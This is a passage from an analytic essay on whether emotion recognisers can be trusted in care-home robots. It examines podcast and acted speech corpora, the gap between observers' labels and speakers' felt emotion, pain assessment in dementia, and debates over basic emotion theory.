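Comparing two corpora of the same kind can separate the effect of language from that of acting. Halmai and Gosztolya (2026), in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, trained a network on English podcasts and tested it on Taiwanese Mandarin recordings, mostly from podcasts, labelled by different people using the same procedure. Without any Mandarin training, its concordance correlations (CCC) were mostly about 0.05 to 0.1 lower than those of a network trained on 100 hours of Mandarin. A change of language alone therefore lowers performance,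 and French may account for part of the loss on the emergency calls.

On the final test, the Mandarin network's CCC was 0.554 for activation but only 0.271 for valence. Halmai and Gosztolya suspect that the cause is the underlying speech model, which was trained mainly on English. If they are right, makers of Chinese or Korean robots can't assume that results on English speech will hold for their users, even if nobody in the English recordings was acting.

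### MSP-Podcast and its competitions

Most current work on unacted speech uses MSP-Podcast, a large corpus of podcast clips. The clips last 3 to 11 seconds, according to *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025), and at least five people label each one. *More Similar than Dissimilar* reports 12,913 raters for the training part of one release, compared with six for IEMOCAP.

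Entrants in two competitions, in 2024 and 2025, sorted podcast clips into eight emotions. The organisers kept the correct labels secret and gave each emotion an equal share of the test clips, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. *1st Place Solution to Odyssey Emotion Recognition Challenge Task1* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the winning entry in the 2024 competition, in which seven models voted on each clip. It reached 37.3% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 35.7%.

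The system in *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) finished in the top three with a macro-F1 above 41%. Narayanan, one of IEMOCAP's creators, was on the team. The system in *Enhancing Speech Emotion Recognition with Graph-Based Multimodal Fusion and Prosodic Features* (Ferreira, Gris and colleagues, 2025) reached 39.8%.

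Entrants could also predict ratings. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry for that task, which scored a CCC of 0.683 for activation, 0.642 for valence and 0.498 for dominance, a mean of 0.608. No team in 2024 had exceeded 0.533. Changes to the data may explain part of this progress, since the organisers' 2025 baseline scored 0.580, above every 2024 entry.

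Scores on the eight emotions have changed little since then. In October 2026, *Audio System One Model* reported an F1 of 0.383 for a fast recogniser that uses only sound, and about 0.40 for the best systems that also use a transcript. These tests may not have used the same clips as the competitions did, so small differences in score are not meaningful.

Most of the difference between 41% on podcasts and nearly 80% on IEMOCAP probably comes from the podcast test having eight emotions instead of four, rather than from its more realistic speech. With four emotions, the best model of Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues had an unweighted accuracy of 65.0% on podcasts after tuning. Watawana and colleagues' voice-only system reached 73% on four classes of IEMOCAP with a session held out. Eight points is a more reasonable estimate of how much accuracy drops on realistic speech, though a rough one,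 because the two models differ.

Acting does not explain the whole of that gap either. *AffectDF* (2026), which compares MSP-Podcast with another acted corpus, points out that the two also differ in recording conditions, speakers, speaking style and whether everyone says the same sentences. Most of these differences apply to IEMOCAP too. The organisers also make the podcast tests easier in one of the ways IEMOCAP's are, by leaving out clips on which the raters could not agree. The 2025 training data, in which entrants could see such clips, contained 15,932 of them, or about 19%.

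### Whether podcasts can stand in for private talk

Podcast speakers have not been told which emotion to show and may be truly amused or upset, but they have chosen to talk in public. The recordings behind MSP-Podcast include more than 6,790 published episodes averaging about 45 minutes, according to *NaturalVoices* (2025), a collection made from the same sources. Hosts and guests want to hold an audience's attention, so they may be livelier and more articulate than they would be at home. They also have reasons to hide some feelings, and few people would let a stranger publish a recording of them confused and crying.

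The labelled clips are not a random sample even of podcasts, because the corpus's creators looked for emotional passages. Even so, the 2025 training data contained 29,243 neutral clips and only 1,120 fearful ones. The labelled corpus has 409 hours, at most 8% of its source material, since *SPARC* (2026) puts the recordings in *NaturalVoices* at 5,049 hours. The competitions tested equal numbers of clips for each emotion. This is fair to rare emotions, but a certifier can learn little from the results about how often a robot's report of fear would be correct on an ordinary day.

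People on podcasts also say a lot about what happened to them and how they felt about it. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that a language model given only automatic transcripts reached 56.4% on the four-emotion task, not far below the 65.0% of the best voice model. A resident who answers a robot with "I'm fine" or "not today" gives it far fewer words to work with. The emergency calls, with their clips of a second or two, may be closer to that situation.

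Background noise makes recognition worse. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues mixed the podcast clips with city sounds as loud as the speech, and their best untuned model's score dropped from 60.9% to 54.6%. A television in a kitchen might lower the score more than traffic, because it produces emotional speech. The researchers also found that accuracy varied much more between speakers in the podcast corpus than in FAU Aibo. Some of that variation may come from speakers with only a few clips, but a model with a good average across podcast speakers could still perform very poorly for one resident.

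Podcast recordings are a better guide to a care robot's performance than acted scenes, but a poor substitute for recordings made in care settings. They cannot show how well a recogniser works on older or ill speakers unless researchers report results for those speakers separately.

### Larger models and naturalistic training data

A maker might reply that much of this evidence concerns old or small systems. The emergency-call network had about 219,000 adjustable parameters, and Vo and colleagues' best system has half a million at most. Current speech models have hundreds of millions or more, and their developers train them on tens of thousands of hours of ordinary speech before introducing emotion labels. On this view, a modern robot's model has been trained on so much natural speech that the limits of an acted corpus hardly matter.

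In the study by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, the model that performed best on podcasts also performed best on IEMOCAP and EMO-DB. It was a large pretrained network that had already learned to rate emotion in podcasts. Recognisers made real progress between the 2024 and 2025 competitions, even if some of it came from the data. Halmai and Gosztolya found that a network trained on English podcasts needed only 20 hours of Mandarin for valence, and even less for activation, to match one trained on 100 hours of Mandarin.

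But pretraining does not guarantee any of this. Vo and colleagues tested wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained network with about 95 million parameters, and its mean accuracy across their 12 pairings was 27.7%, lower than that of three far smaller systems. On FAU Aibo, the large models barely improved on the 2009 results. German children's speech is unlike most of the speech those models were trained on, but so is much of the speech in a care home. Across all the models that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tried, neither newer nor larger models reliably scored better. They had too little computing power to tune every model fully, and they did not test large audio language models, so their results don't rule out that the newest systems do much better.

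General-purpose audio models have so far been less accurate than specialised ones when they aren't trained for the task. *Audio System One Model* reports an F1 of about 0.31 on podcasts for Qwen2.5-Omni, the best of those it tested. A bigger problem was that every model's probabilities for the emotions were further from the listeners' votes than the same average answer for every recording would have been. A robot that sends an alert only when it is "90% sure" of distress needs better probabilities. These were open models of modest size, and the largest commercial ones may be better calibrated, which a maker could easily test.

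A robot whose maker trained a large model on thousands of hours of podcasts may be quite good at recognising spontaneous emotion, but its score on IEMOCAP is still weak evidence for that. The podcast-trained model described above happened to score about the same on IEMOCAP as on new podcast speakers, because the easier clips made up for the unfamiliar corpus. Its score on EMO-DB greatly overstated how well it did on those speakers. Nobody could have known which acted corpus would give an accurate estimate without also testing the model on podcasts.

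The experiments with extra training suggest a more useful approach, which is to record consenting residents. A few hundred labelled clips or a few hours of speech from the new setting can improve a recogniser substantially, so a maker has a commercial reason to do this. If the maker keeps some of those residents out of the training data, their recordings can also be used for the test that premise 2 was meant to make unnecessary.

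## Felt emotion and the emotion that observers perceive

A maker who records residents still has to decide what counts as the right answer for each recording. The tests described so far mostly used observers' labels. Premise 3 is that these labels track what people feel.

### A cheerful voice and a painful hip

Suppose a nurse near the end of a long shift looks in on an 85-year-old woman with a bad hip, who says brightly that she has had a lovely morning. The woman feels pain and some worry but means to show contentment. Her voice is lively, perhaps with a slight catch as she moves in her chair, and the nurse perceives her as cheerful.

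If a woman in pain sounded cheerful, three raters who heard a recording of her would probably all label it "happy". A robot that also answered "happy" would get full marks, but it would record her state incorrectly in her file. More recordings labelled the same way would not help, because they would teach the robot to make the raters' mistake more consistently. Pain is not an emotion, but it is unpleasant, so a high valence rating would also be wrong.

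Residents have reasons to hide pain. Pichler, Eglseer and colleagues (2026), in *Pain and Pain Management in Austrian Nursing Home Residents' Daily Lives*, interviewed 28 people in one nursing home who had been in pain during the previous week. Many kept quiet about it because the staff were always in a hurry, and some did not want to burden their children either. One resident did not tell the night staff because "they have enough work to do at night anyway." Some saw talking about pain as whining. The study did not examine how these residents sounded to the nurses, so it is evidence of a motive for hiding pain but not of how well people hide it.

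A recogniser's accuracy against observers' labels can leave wide uncertainty about how often it identifies what the speaker felt. Suppose it matches the observers' label on 80% of clips, and that label matches the speaker's feeling on 60%. The recogniser could be right about the feeling on as few as 40% of the clips, if it reproduced all of the observers' mistakes, or on as many as 80%, if it departed from their labels only where they were wrong and always gave the correct answer there.

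Research on emotion in written text has the same problem. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) separates the emotion a writer feels from the one the writer expresses and the one a reader perceives. Most labelled collections of text are supposed to capture expressed emotion, but their labels commonly come from readers.

### How IEMOCAP's actors rated themselves

For IEMOCAP, Busso and colleagues had six of the ten actors label their own improvised turns, and compared their answers with the outside raters' majority label. On average, the actors matched it 60% of the time and the outside raters matched it 79% of the time. Individual actors ranged from 44% to 79%, and the highest-scoring actor matched the majority label slightly more often than the raters of her own turns did.

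The comparison favours the raters, as Busso and colleagues acknowledge, because the majority label comes from the raters' own votes. With three raters and one vote each, at least two must have chosen the majority label, so their average match cannot fall below 67%. Even raters who picked labels at random would reach 67% on the turns where two of them happened to agree. The actors' votes did not count towards the majority, so their score had no such minimum. Busso and colleagues also left out every turn without a majority label.

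Busso and Narayanan (2008), in *The expression and perception of emotions*, corrected for both problems. They dropped the majority label and measured how agreement changed when they added one person's labels to everyone else's. Adding an actor lowered kappa for all six actors, from 0.343 to 0.321 on average. Adding an outside rater raised it for four of the six raters, and the average rose from 0.270 to 0.279. These changes are small, but the actors were also further from the group on a second measure, based on how widely the votes were spread, and that difference was statistically significant. The mismatch is therefore real, but much less dramatic than the gap between 60% and 79%.

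Much of the disagreement between actors and raters seems to be about words. The actors chose "other" for 9.6% of turns, compared with 1.4% for the raters, and wrote in labels such as "irritation" and "curious". But their ratings of valence, activation and dominance did not differ significantly from the raters'. An actor and a rater could apparently agree on how unpleasant a moment was and disagree about what to call it. Whether such words fit at all is a separate dispute.

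It is also unclear whether an actor's self-rating reports what the actor felt. The actors watched their own videos and labelled them with the same software as the students. When an actress who played a furious passenger labels her performance "angry", she may mean that she felt angry, that she was trying to look angry, or that she looks angry on the screen. She also knew which emotion the scenario called for. Busso and Narayanan assumed only that self-ratings are closer to the *intended* emotion, and they noted that trained actors may attend to different cues from other people. They still concluded that listeners' labels may not describe what a speaker truly conveys, but they considered those labels the best approximation available when the speaker has not been asked.

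### Training on observers, testing on speakers

In January 2026, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost reported the most direct test of premise 3 for speech in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*. They trained models on observers' ratings of clips from MSP-Podcast, then tested them on speakers' ratings of themselves in two other corpora. One was IEMOCAP, with 2,411 turns that the actors had rated. The other was MuSE, with 273 monologues of about two minutes each by people who were not acting. These speakers rated their own valence and activation immediately afterward.

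The table gives the concordance correlations (CCC). The voice model received only sound, and the text model only a transcript.

| Comparison | MuSE activation | MuSE valence | IEMOCAP activation | IEMOCAP valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice model with observers | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Voice model with speakers | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Text model with observers | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
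| Text model with speakers | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Observers with speakers | −0.04 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

On MuSE, the voice model predicted moderately well how aroused speakers sounded to observers, but its predictions were almost unrelated to how aroused the speakers said they were. Even a model that reproduced the observers' ratings perfectly would have scored about zero against the speakers' ratings, because the two sets of ratings did not agree on arousal. Agreement with the speakers was higher on valence, at about 0.3 for most models, but still weak.

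The length of the monologues may explain part of the failure. Observers rated segments of about 12 seconds, whereas speakers gave one rating for the whole two minutes, so a speaker could sound agitated in one segment of a monologue that felt calm overall. But when El-Tawil and colleagues averaged the observers' ratings over each monologue, agreement on valence rose only to 0.35, and agreement on activation fell to −0.18.

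In the IEMOCAP columns, observers and actors agreed well on valence, and the voice model performed almost as well against the actors' ratings as against the observers'. A maker who looked only at these results would think premise 3 was fairly well supported. El-Tawil and colleagues attribute the closer agreement mainly to timing, because IEMOCAP's actors rated themselves after watching the recording again. They therefore saw the same face and heard the same voice as an outside rater. The woman with the bad hip might also agree that she looked happy if she saw a video of that morning. However, the two corpora differ in acting as well as timing, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

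Rating emotions after re-watching a recording is practical because speakers can't stop every few seconds during a conversation to rate their mood. But a care robot needs to recognize how a resident feels as it responds to her, so a certifier should ask when the speakers in a test gave their ratings.

El-Tawil and colleagues also trained the podcast models further on the IEMOCAP actors' self-ratings, so that the models learned from speakers' labels instead of observers'. The text model's CCC for valence on MuSE rose slightly, from 0.32 to 0.34. The voice model's fell from 0.26 to 0.04, which they attributed to the acting in IEMOCAP. Replacing observers' labels with actors' own therefore does not correct for the acting in a corpus, at least for systems that rely on the voice.

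Their most hopeful result is that models did better when speakers talked about things that mattered to them personally. A language model, gpt-oss-20B, scored each sample's personal significance to the speaker from 1 to 5, taking account of factors such as whether the events were real or hypothetical. On the most significant samples, models reached a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) for valence of about 0.6 to 0.8. On MuSE samples with scores of 1 or 2, agreement was close to zero.

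This is plausible, because people who talk about something important to them may say more about how it affects them. But the best result on MuSE, 0.8, came from gpt-oss-20B, the same model that chose which samples counted as significant. The researchers checked only a random tenth of its scores for obvious errors. CCC also tends to be higher when ratings are more spread out, and significant stories may have more spread-out ratings because they are either very pleasant or very unpleasant. El-Tawil and colleagues report almost no correlation between significance and valence, but there would also be almost none if significant samples were extreme in both directions.

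If the finding holds up, a robot would recognize a resident's emotions best when she talks about her late husband and worst when she answers a routine question about how she slept. It would not help with her bad hip, which matters a great deal to her but goes unmentioned.

### Authors, customers and people using robots

Studies outside speech have found similar gaps. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who labelled their own posts using 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people and five language models then labelled each post. Their agreement with the writers' own labels ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. One person wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism, which a stranger could hardly have worked out from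 the words.

People who shared the author's age group, gender and race did a little better than others, with a macro F1 score of 0.32 compared with 0.28. The language models did best, at 0.40, so software can come closer than human strangers to an author's own account. The scores are low partly because the 28 options included fine distinctions. The people who wrote the posts also labelled the emotions they believed their posts *expressed*, so the study did not measure feeling directly. The advantage of similar people still matters for care robots, because the students who labelled IEMOCAP have little in common with an 85-year-old resident.

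*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared customers' own emotion labels for their messages in service conversations with outside annotators' labels. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.21. Some mismatches were between similar emotions, as when annotators labelled relief as gratitude. In others, annotators labelled a message neutral when the customer had reported annoyance, an error that would matter more to a carer.

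In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) deliberately had a delivery robot stop too far from each of 40 participants. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, described each participant's emotion from video, and the researchers compared the meaning of its description with that of the participant's own. The average similarity was 0.693, where 1 means identical. In a separate task, the model's descriptions had a similarity of 0.860 to those of observers. The difference in tasks could account for some of the gap, but the researchers think it more likely that the model's descriptions reflect the emotion observers perceive rather than the one the person feels.

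Even 0.693 is less impressive than it looks, because scores on this measure run high. A much cruder system, with output such as "neutral person, scissors, chair", scored 0.771 against the observers' descriptions. Of the 40 participants, 31 preferred an apology adapted to the emotion the robot had inferred over a fixed apology. But the robot's inferences were not significantly closer to the self-reports of these 31 than to those of the other nine, so a maker cannot use customer satisfaction as evidence that a robot recognises feelings.

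In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026), 20 people aged 22 to 90 talked to a humanoid robot and then said what they had felt. When they reported an emotion that the robot's facial emotion recogniser could output, the recogniser was right 23.8% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing. The published counts imply that it was right in 5 of 21 conversations, and that always answering "happy" would have been right in 14. The recogniser classified most people who said they had been attentive as disgusted. A language model that used only the participants' words was right in 45% of all conversations, but it sometimes mistook the mood of a story for the mood of the person telling it.

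The face recogniser's failure is not clear evidence against premise 3, because Dragut and colleagues did not collect observers' labels, and a human observer might have seen that these people were concentrating. Their experiment does show why a maker should include self-reports in a test. Without them, the robot would have logged a group of mostly calm or happy users as disgusted and angry.

### When people misreport their own feelings

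Self-report is no gold standard either. Busso and Narayanan point out that people may not be aware of their own emotional state, and Li and colleagues concede that outsiders cannot verify whether an author's label reflects the author's feelings. The woman with the bad hip might tell a researcher that she is fine, just as she told the nurse. *Testing the Implementation of the PAIN-CPG-EIT*, a trial protocol on pain in older patients, lists many reasons patients play down pain, including embarrassment, fear of medication and the hope of going home sooner. Others may exaggerate so that staff take them seriously. The protocol recommends asking without judgement, several times a day.

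Unreliable self-reports weaken the evidence above, but only partly. In standard test theory, if only half of the variation in people's ratings reflected how they felt and the rest were random error, a perfect recogniser could still reach a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71. Ordinary random error therefore cannot explain a CCC of 0.03. Flaws in self-report also don't make observers right, since the woman's cheerful answer would mislead them too.

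Residents who can no longer answer are a harder case. Care staff have dealt with this problem for decades when assessing pain, and their methods are the best available model for a robot maker. According to *Measuring what matters* (Austen, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), self-report remains the basis of pain assessment, and people with moderate cognitive impairment can often still choose between "no pain", "mild", "moderate" and "severe". A diagnosis of dementia is therefore no reason to stop asking residents what they feel.

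When residents cannot describe their pain, staff use observational scales. PAINAD has five items (breathing, negative sounds, facial expression, body language and whether the person can be consoled), each scored from 0 to 2. With MOBID-2, the carer guides the resident through movements, such as turning over in bed, and watches for signs of pain. Researchers can check how well such scales reflect felt pain by testing them on people who can still describe it. *Development and Validation of a Short Version (PAIC6) of the Pain Assessment* reports that PAINAD agrees well with self-reported pain. A robot maker could do the same for anxiety or low mood, but would need a scale that researchers had validated for that state.

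McLennan, Winters and colleagues, in *Pain Assessment in Dementia*, reviewed 26 of these scales and judged most of the studies behind them to be of low quality. Austen and colleagues describe a woman of 84 with Alzheimer's disease who cried and resisted when staff dressed her because her shoulder hurt. After a course of prednisone, she stopped resisting and cried and screamed less, but her MOBID-2 score for this kind of pain fell only from 7 to 6. A certifier who used the scale alone would have concluded that she had barely improved.

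Large-scale records show that self-reports and staff assessments both understate pain in people with cognitive impairment. *Multiple imputation to quantify misclassification in observational studies of the cognitively impaired* used data on 770,139 American nursing home residents to estimate how much pain would have been recorded if they had not been impaired. Residents' own reports were below that estimate by 4.5 percentage points among those with moderate impairment and 10.2 points among those with severe impairment. Staff assessments were 7.2 points below it in both groups. The two methods mostly covered different residents, so the figures do not establish which is better, but neither is safe to use as ground truth.

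Relatives can add what a scale lacks, which is knowledge of what is normal for the person. A daughter may know, for example, that her mother hums when something hurts. Austen and colleagues recommend including relatives' views, along with repeated observation and a note of what the resident was doing at the time. But some of the residents Pichler and colleagues interviewed hid their pain from their children too, so a relative's judgement is only one more piece of evidence about what the resident feels.

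When one observational tool is tested against another and they give different results, the comparison cannot show which is closer to what patients feel. This happened with PainChek, a phone app that scans a person's face for three seconds for signs of pain, after which a carer answers questions about voice, movement and behaviour. Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, compared it with PAINAD in 63 patients with dementia. The correlation was 0.787 after the patients had moved and 0.528 at rest. The same researcher filled in both scales for a given patient, which may have raised these figures. PAINAD's usual threshold indicated pain in 40% of patients at rest, while only 14% of PainChek ratings at rest indicated even mild pain.

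For residents who cannot report their feelings, the most defensible criterion probably combines three kinds of evidence. Someone who knows the resident and has not seen the robot's output would score them on a validated scale several times, including during movement or care. Relatives would give their view separately. Staff would record whether the signs faded after treatment or comfort, as they did in the case of the painful shoulder. The maker would report how often the robot agreed with each source, not a single combined figure. For residents who can answer, the test should start from what they say in private at the time.

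### Claiming only that someone sounds sad

A maker could avoid most of this by having the robot report only *apparent* emotion, such as "sounds cheerful", and not what the person feels. Observers' labels are the right criterion for such reports, because the reports are about what observers would perceive. Premise 3 is then unnecessary, but the other premises remain. The maker would still have to show, for instance, that the robot's reports match the judgments of people who listen to older residents, not just those of students who watch actors.

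The FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, set a precedent in how it describes PainChek. In its order, the FDA calls the app "observational pain assessment" software that assists health professionals, and limits it to non-verbal patients with moderate to severe dementia in nursing homes. The FDA does not claim in that order that the app detects how much pain someone feels, and it leaves the judgement to a trained person.

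Reports of apparent emotion could be useful. A robot could lower its voice when someone sounds upset, or tell a carer that a resident has sounded flatter than usual since Tuesday. The carer would treat this as a reason to ask the resident how they feel. A robot is also present at hours when no one else is, so it can report changes that an attentive visitor would have noticed.

If a resident sounds distressed, somebody should check on her, and little is lost if she turns out to be fine. But a resident who sounds cheerful may be hiding distress, so her tone is no reason to skip the visit or record that she is free of pain. A certificate for recognising apparent emotion would therefore have to prohibit using "happy" or "neutral" labels to reduce care. It would also have to cover the wording on the carer's screen. A busy nurse who reads "Mood: happy" will take it as a statement about how the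 resident feels, whatever the manual says. If the screen reads "sounded cheerful at 9.15; not asked about pain", she can see that she still needs to ask.

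## Whether discrete emotion labels fit what people feel and show

A robot has to report its results in words or numbers, whether it claims to detect how a resident feels or only how she sounds. Premise 4 is that the label set fits the states that matter. Most recognisers pick one word per clip from a short list. This works if people are usually in one of the listed states at a time and each state has recognisable signs. Psychologists have argued about both conditions for decades, mostly using evidence about faces.

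### What basic emotion theory claims

According to basic emotion theory, humans evolved a small number of distinct emotions, each with its own bodily response and function. Fear, for instance, prepares the body for escape. The psychologist Paul Ekman, the theory's best-known proponent, argued that each basic emotion also has a distinctive signal that people in every culture recognise. Most research has used six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Theorists dispute the exact list, but van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023), in *Basic emotions or constructed emotions*, report a consensus on at least five, the same list without surprise.

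The theory makes one claim about which emotions exist and another about whether each has a recognisable signal. The first could be true even if the second is false. For example, fear could be a distinct biological state even if frightened people's faces had little in common. An emotion recogniser depends on the second claim because it receives only signals.

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) explain in their critical review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, that Ekman's theory assumes a typical facial pattern for each emotion, such as lowered brows, wide eyes and tight lips for anger, but allows some movements to be missing on a given occasion. The theory's defenders attribute larger departures, such as smiling when angry, to other causes, for example social rules about which emotions to show.

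Dacher Keltner and Alan Cowen have moved furthest from the original six emotions. They argue that there are more than twenty, that people express them with the face, voice and body together, and that they blend into one another, as anxiety does into fear. Keltner has also written that no set of facial or vocal cues corresponds one-to-one with every experience of an emotion.

Neither version of the theory supports the four classes that most IEMOCAP studies use. Fear is on both lists but not among the four, probably because IEMOCAP contains so few examples of it. Premise 4 is therefore doubtful even if basic emotion theory is right.

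### Three tests for reading a face

Barrett and colleagues examine the popular belief that anyone can read a person's emotion from the face, and they say they are not judging Ekman's theory. A person or an app that labels a scowl "angry" is estimating the probability that someone who scowls is angry. Barrett and colleagues ask whether the expression appears when the emotion does (reliability), whether it appears only then (specificity), and whether both hold across situations and cultures (generality).

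The best figures on reliability come from Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* They combined studies that had evoked one of the six emotions and recorded people's faces. The complete predicted expression appeared in about 13% of cases, and a complete or partial one in 23%. The correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and the intensity of the predicted expression averaged 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

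Durán and Fernández-Dols conclude that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a published comment on their work, draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, noting that the association between the emotions and the predicted expressions is larger than 76% of the effects found in earlier meta-analyses in personality and social psychology.

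Both sides can be right, because they use "reliably" in different senses. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that emotions and faces are connected, which is what a theorist wants to know. But variation in one accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other (0.30²). A robot that waited for the complete expression would miss roughly seven in eight emotional episodes.

The comment also objects that the main analyses left out studies comparing the same person at different times, and argues that including them would have strengthened the association. This could matter for care robots, which usually serve one person and could learn how her face changes. A maker would have to show that the robot learns this, since a recogniser trained on ten actors has no data about her.

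Specificity is harder to assess because most studies don't report how often an expression appears without the emotion. Barrett and colleagues cite two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 fighters in one study and 25 of 119 in the other produced a "Duchenne" smile, which raises the cheeks, wrinkles the corners of the eyes and is reputed to be the sign of real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than self-reported happiness did. People also scowl when they are confused or concentrating, which may be why the robot tested by Dragut and colleagues classified attentive people as disgusted.

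Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured spontaneous facial movements during emotion in a small, remote society, where evidence on whether expressions generalize across cultures would be most informative. Researchers have mostly asked people in such societies to pose expressions or label photographs. In one early study, Americans chose from six words to identify emotions posed by nine Fore people of Papua New Guinea. They were right 73% of the time for happiness, 51% for anger and 18% for fear, the last being about what guessing would give. Trobriand Islanders, also in Papua New Guinea, interpret the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners associate with fear as a threat.

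Barrett and colleagues add that no measure of emotion is free of human judgement. In anger, for example, blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same. Any study of expressions must therefore rely on the participant, an observer or the scientist to judge which emotion was present.

### Professional actors and 604 scenarios

Actors want audiences to understand them, so a test on actors might favour fixed expressions. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) studied 604 photographs from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*. Schatz had given each actor a detailed situation, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his gleaming Harley.

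One group of participants read the scenarios without the photographs and rated how strongly each evoked 13 emotions. Le Mau and colleagues assigned each scenario to its highest-rated emotion. Trained coders then recorded which facial movements each actor had made, and the researchers compared these with the predicted expression:

match = 2 × shared movements / (movements in the photograph + movements in the prediction)

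If the theory predicts four movements and the actor makes six, including two of the predicted ones, the match is 2 × 2 / 10 = 0.4, which Le Mau and colleagues count as moderate. The median match reached 0.4 for only four emotions: awe, happiness, fear and surprise. The result for awe is based on two photographs. Restricting the analysis to the most intense scenarios did not improve the match.

Le Mau and colleagues summarise the results for anger by saying that the actors scowled about 30% of the time when portraying it, and that about half of all scowls went with some other emotion. Anger accounted for 128 of the 604 scenarios, or 21%, and it is probably much less common in a care home. If residents were angry in 5% of the moments that a robot judged, and scowled at the same rates as the actors, the share of scowls that meant anger would be

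(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.081 × 0.95) ≈ 16%

where 0.081 is the rate of scowling in the other portrayals, worked out from the actors' figures.

The study used photographs, which omit movement that may carry much of the information. Schatz was making art books and may have preferred unusual faces. The study applied the thresholds for "weak" and "moderate" to partial overlap of facial movements, but they originally applied to the share of people who choose the expected word for a face. The actors' own feelings were unknown, so the study can show how skilled people portray emotion but not how emotion shows in people who are not acting.

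The finding supports Busso and Narayanan's view that actors with a situation to work from, as in IEMOCAP, produce something richer than stock expressions. However, a single word is less likely to describe richer acting.

Context also changed how people judged faces. When participants saw a face together with its scenario, their ratings correlated more strongly with ratings of the scenario alone (median correlation 0.84) than with ratings of the face alone (0.66). A recogniser that receives a three-second clip has no scenario to use. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett illustrates the effect of context with a close-up of Serena Williams, which takes on a different meaning once the viewer learns that she has just beaten her sister at the 2008 US Open.

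### More categories, more context and other channels

Cowen, Keltner and colleagues replied to this kind of criticism with much larger datasets. In a 2021 *Nature* study, they used a neural network to find 16 types of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each type was associated with particular contexts, and about 70% of this pattern was the same across 12 regions of the world.

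The study is strong evidence against the idea that expressions are arbitrary or purely local, but it is compatible with the view of Barrett and colleagues, who also expect expressions to depend on context. It cannot show what people felt, because the network learned its categories from human raters and nobody asked the people in the videos about their feelings. The results give robot makers a reason to use information about the situation, such as whether a visitor has just left. IEMOCAP clips cannot supply that information for a care home.

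Cowen and Keltner first based their case for many emotion categories on people's reports of their experience. *What Is Complex/Emotional About Emotional Complexity?* describes their study, in which 853 people watched short films and reported their responses. Cowen and Keltner distinguished 27 kinds of emotional experience, with gradual transitions between many of them. On this account, emotion words describe experience well, but a list of four or six is too short and its boundaries are too sharp.

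Older theorists also allowed for mixtures. According to the meta-analysis *Eliciting mixed emotions*, Carroll Izard thought that basic emotions could combine like colours on a palette. But *A New, Better BET*, which defends a revised basic emotion theory, accepts the objection that no blend of simpler emotions can fully account for guilt or love, because they also involve particular thoughts. The same seems true of loneliness, which involves a sense of lacking company, so a robot could not represent it by reporting 60% sadness and 40% fear.

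Results on faces do not carry over directly to voices or words. Durán and Fernández-Dols measured facial movements, but a person whose face hardly moves may still sound upset. The 2021 field study by Juslin's group found acoustic differences between emotions in everyday speech. Cowen and colleagues reported in 2019 that listeners in the United States and India could distinguish at least 12 kinds of emotion in tone of voice, but all the speakers were actors. A resident can also say that she is lonely, which is far more specific than any facial expression.

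People may also recognise emotions better when several channels are combined. *Dynamic multimodal expressions support inference of both presence and relative salience* (Israelsson, Sandberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving expressions can help observers infer which emotions are present in a blend and which is stronger. A recogniser that outputs one word could not report the blend or the relative strength of its emotions, even if it detected both.

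### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Barrett's alternative is the theory of constructed emotion, in which the brain makes each instance of an emotion from bodily sensations, past experience and learned concepts, so instances of anger can differ greatly. In 2025, Barrett and 15 co-authors criticised van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger for errors in their attempt to reconcile this theory with basic emotion theories. Van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret replied in *Beyond right and wrong* (2025) that the two camps largely ask different questions. They define emotion as the body's regulatory response to an event, and feeling as the mental representation of the bodily changes. In their view, basic emotion theories mostly concern the response, and constructed emotion mostly concerns the feeling.

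If they are right, the dispute is smaller than it looks. But their compromise is little help to someone selling a smile detector, because they say smiles may accompany many different feelings. They also say that smiles in tense situations, in humans and other primates, share a submissive or appeasing function. A resident who smiles at an impatient carer may be showing submission or appeasement.

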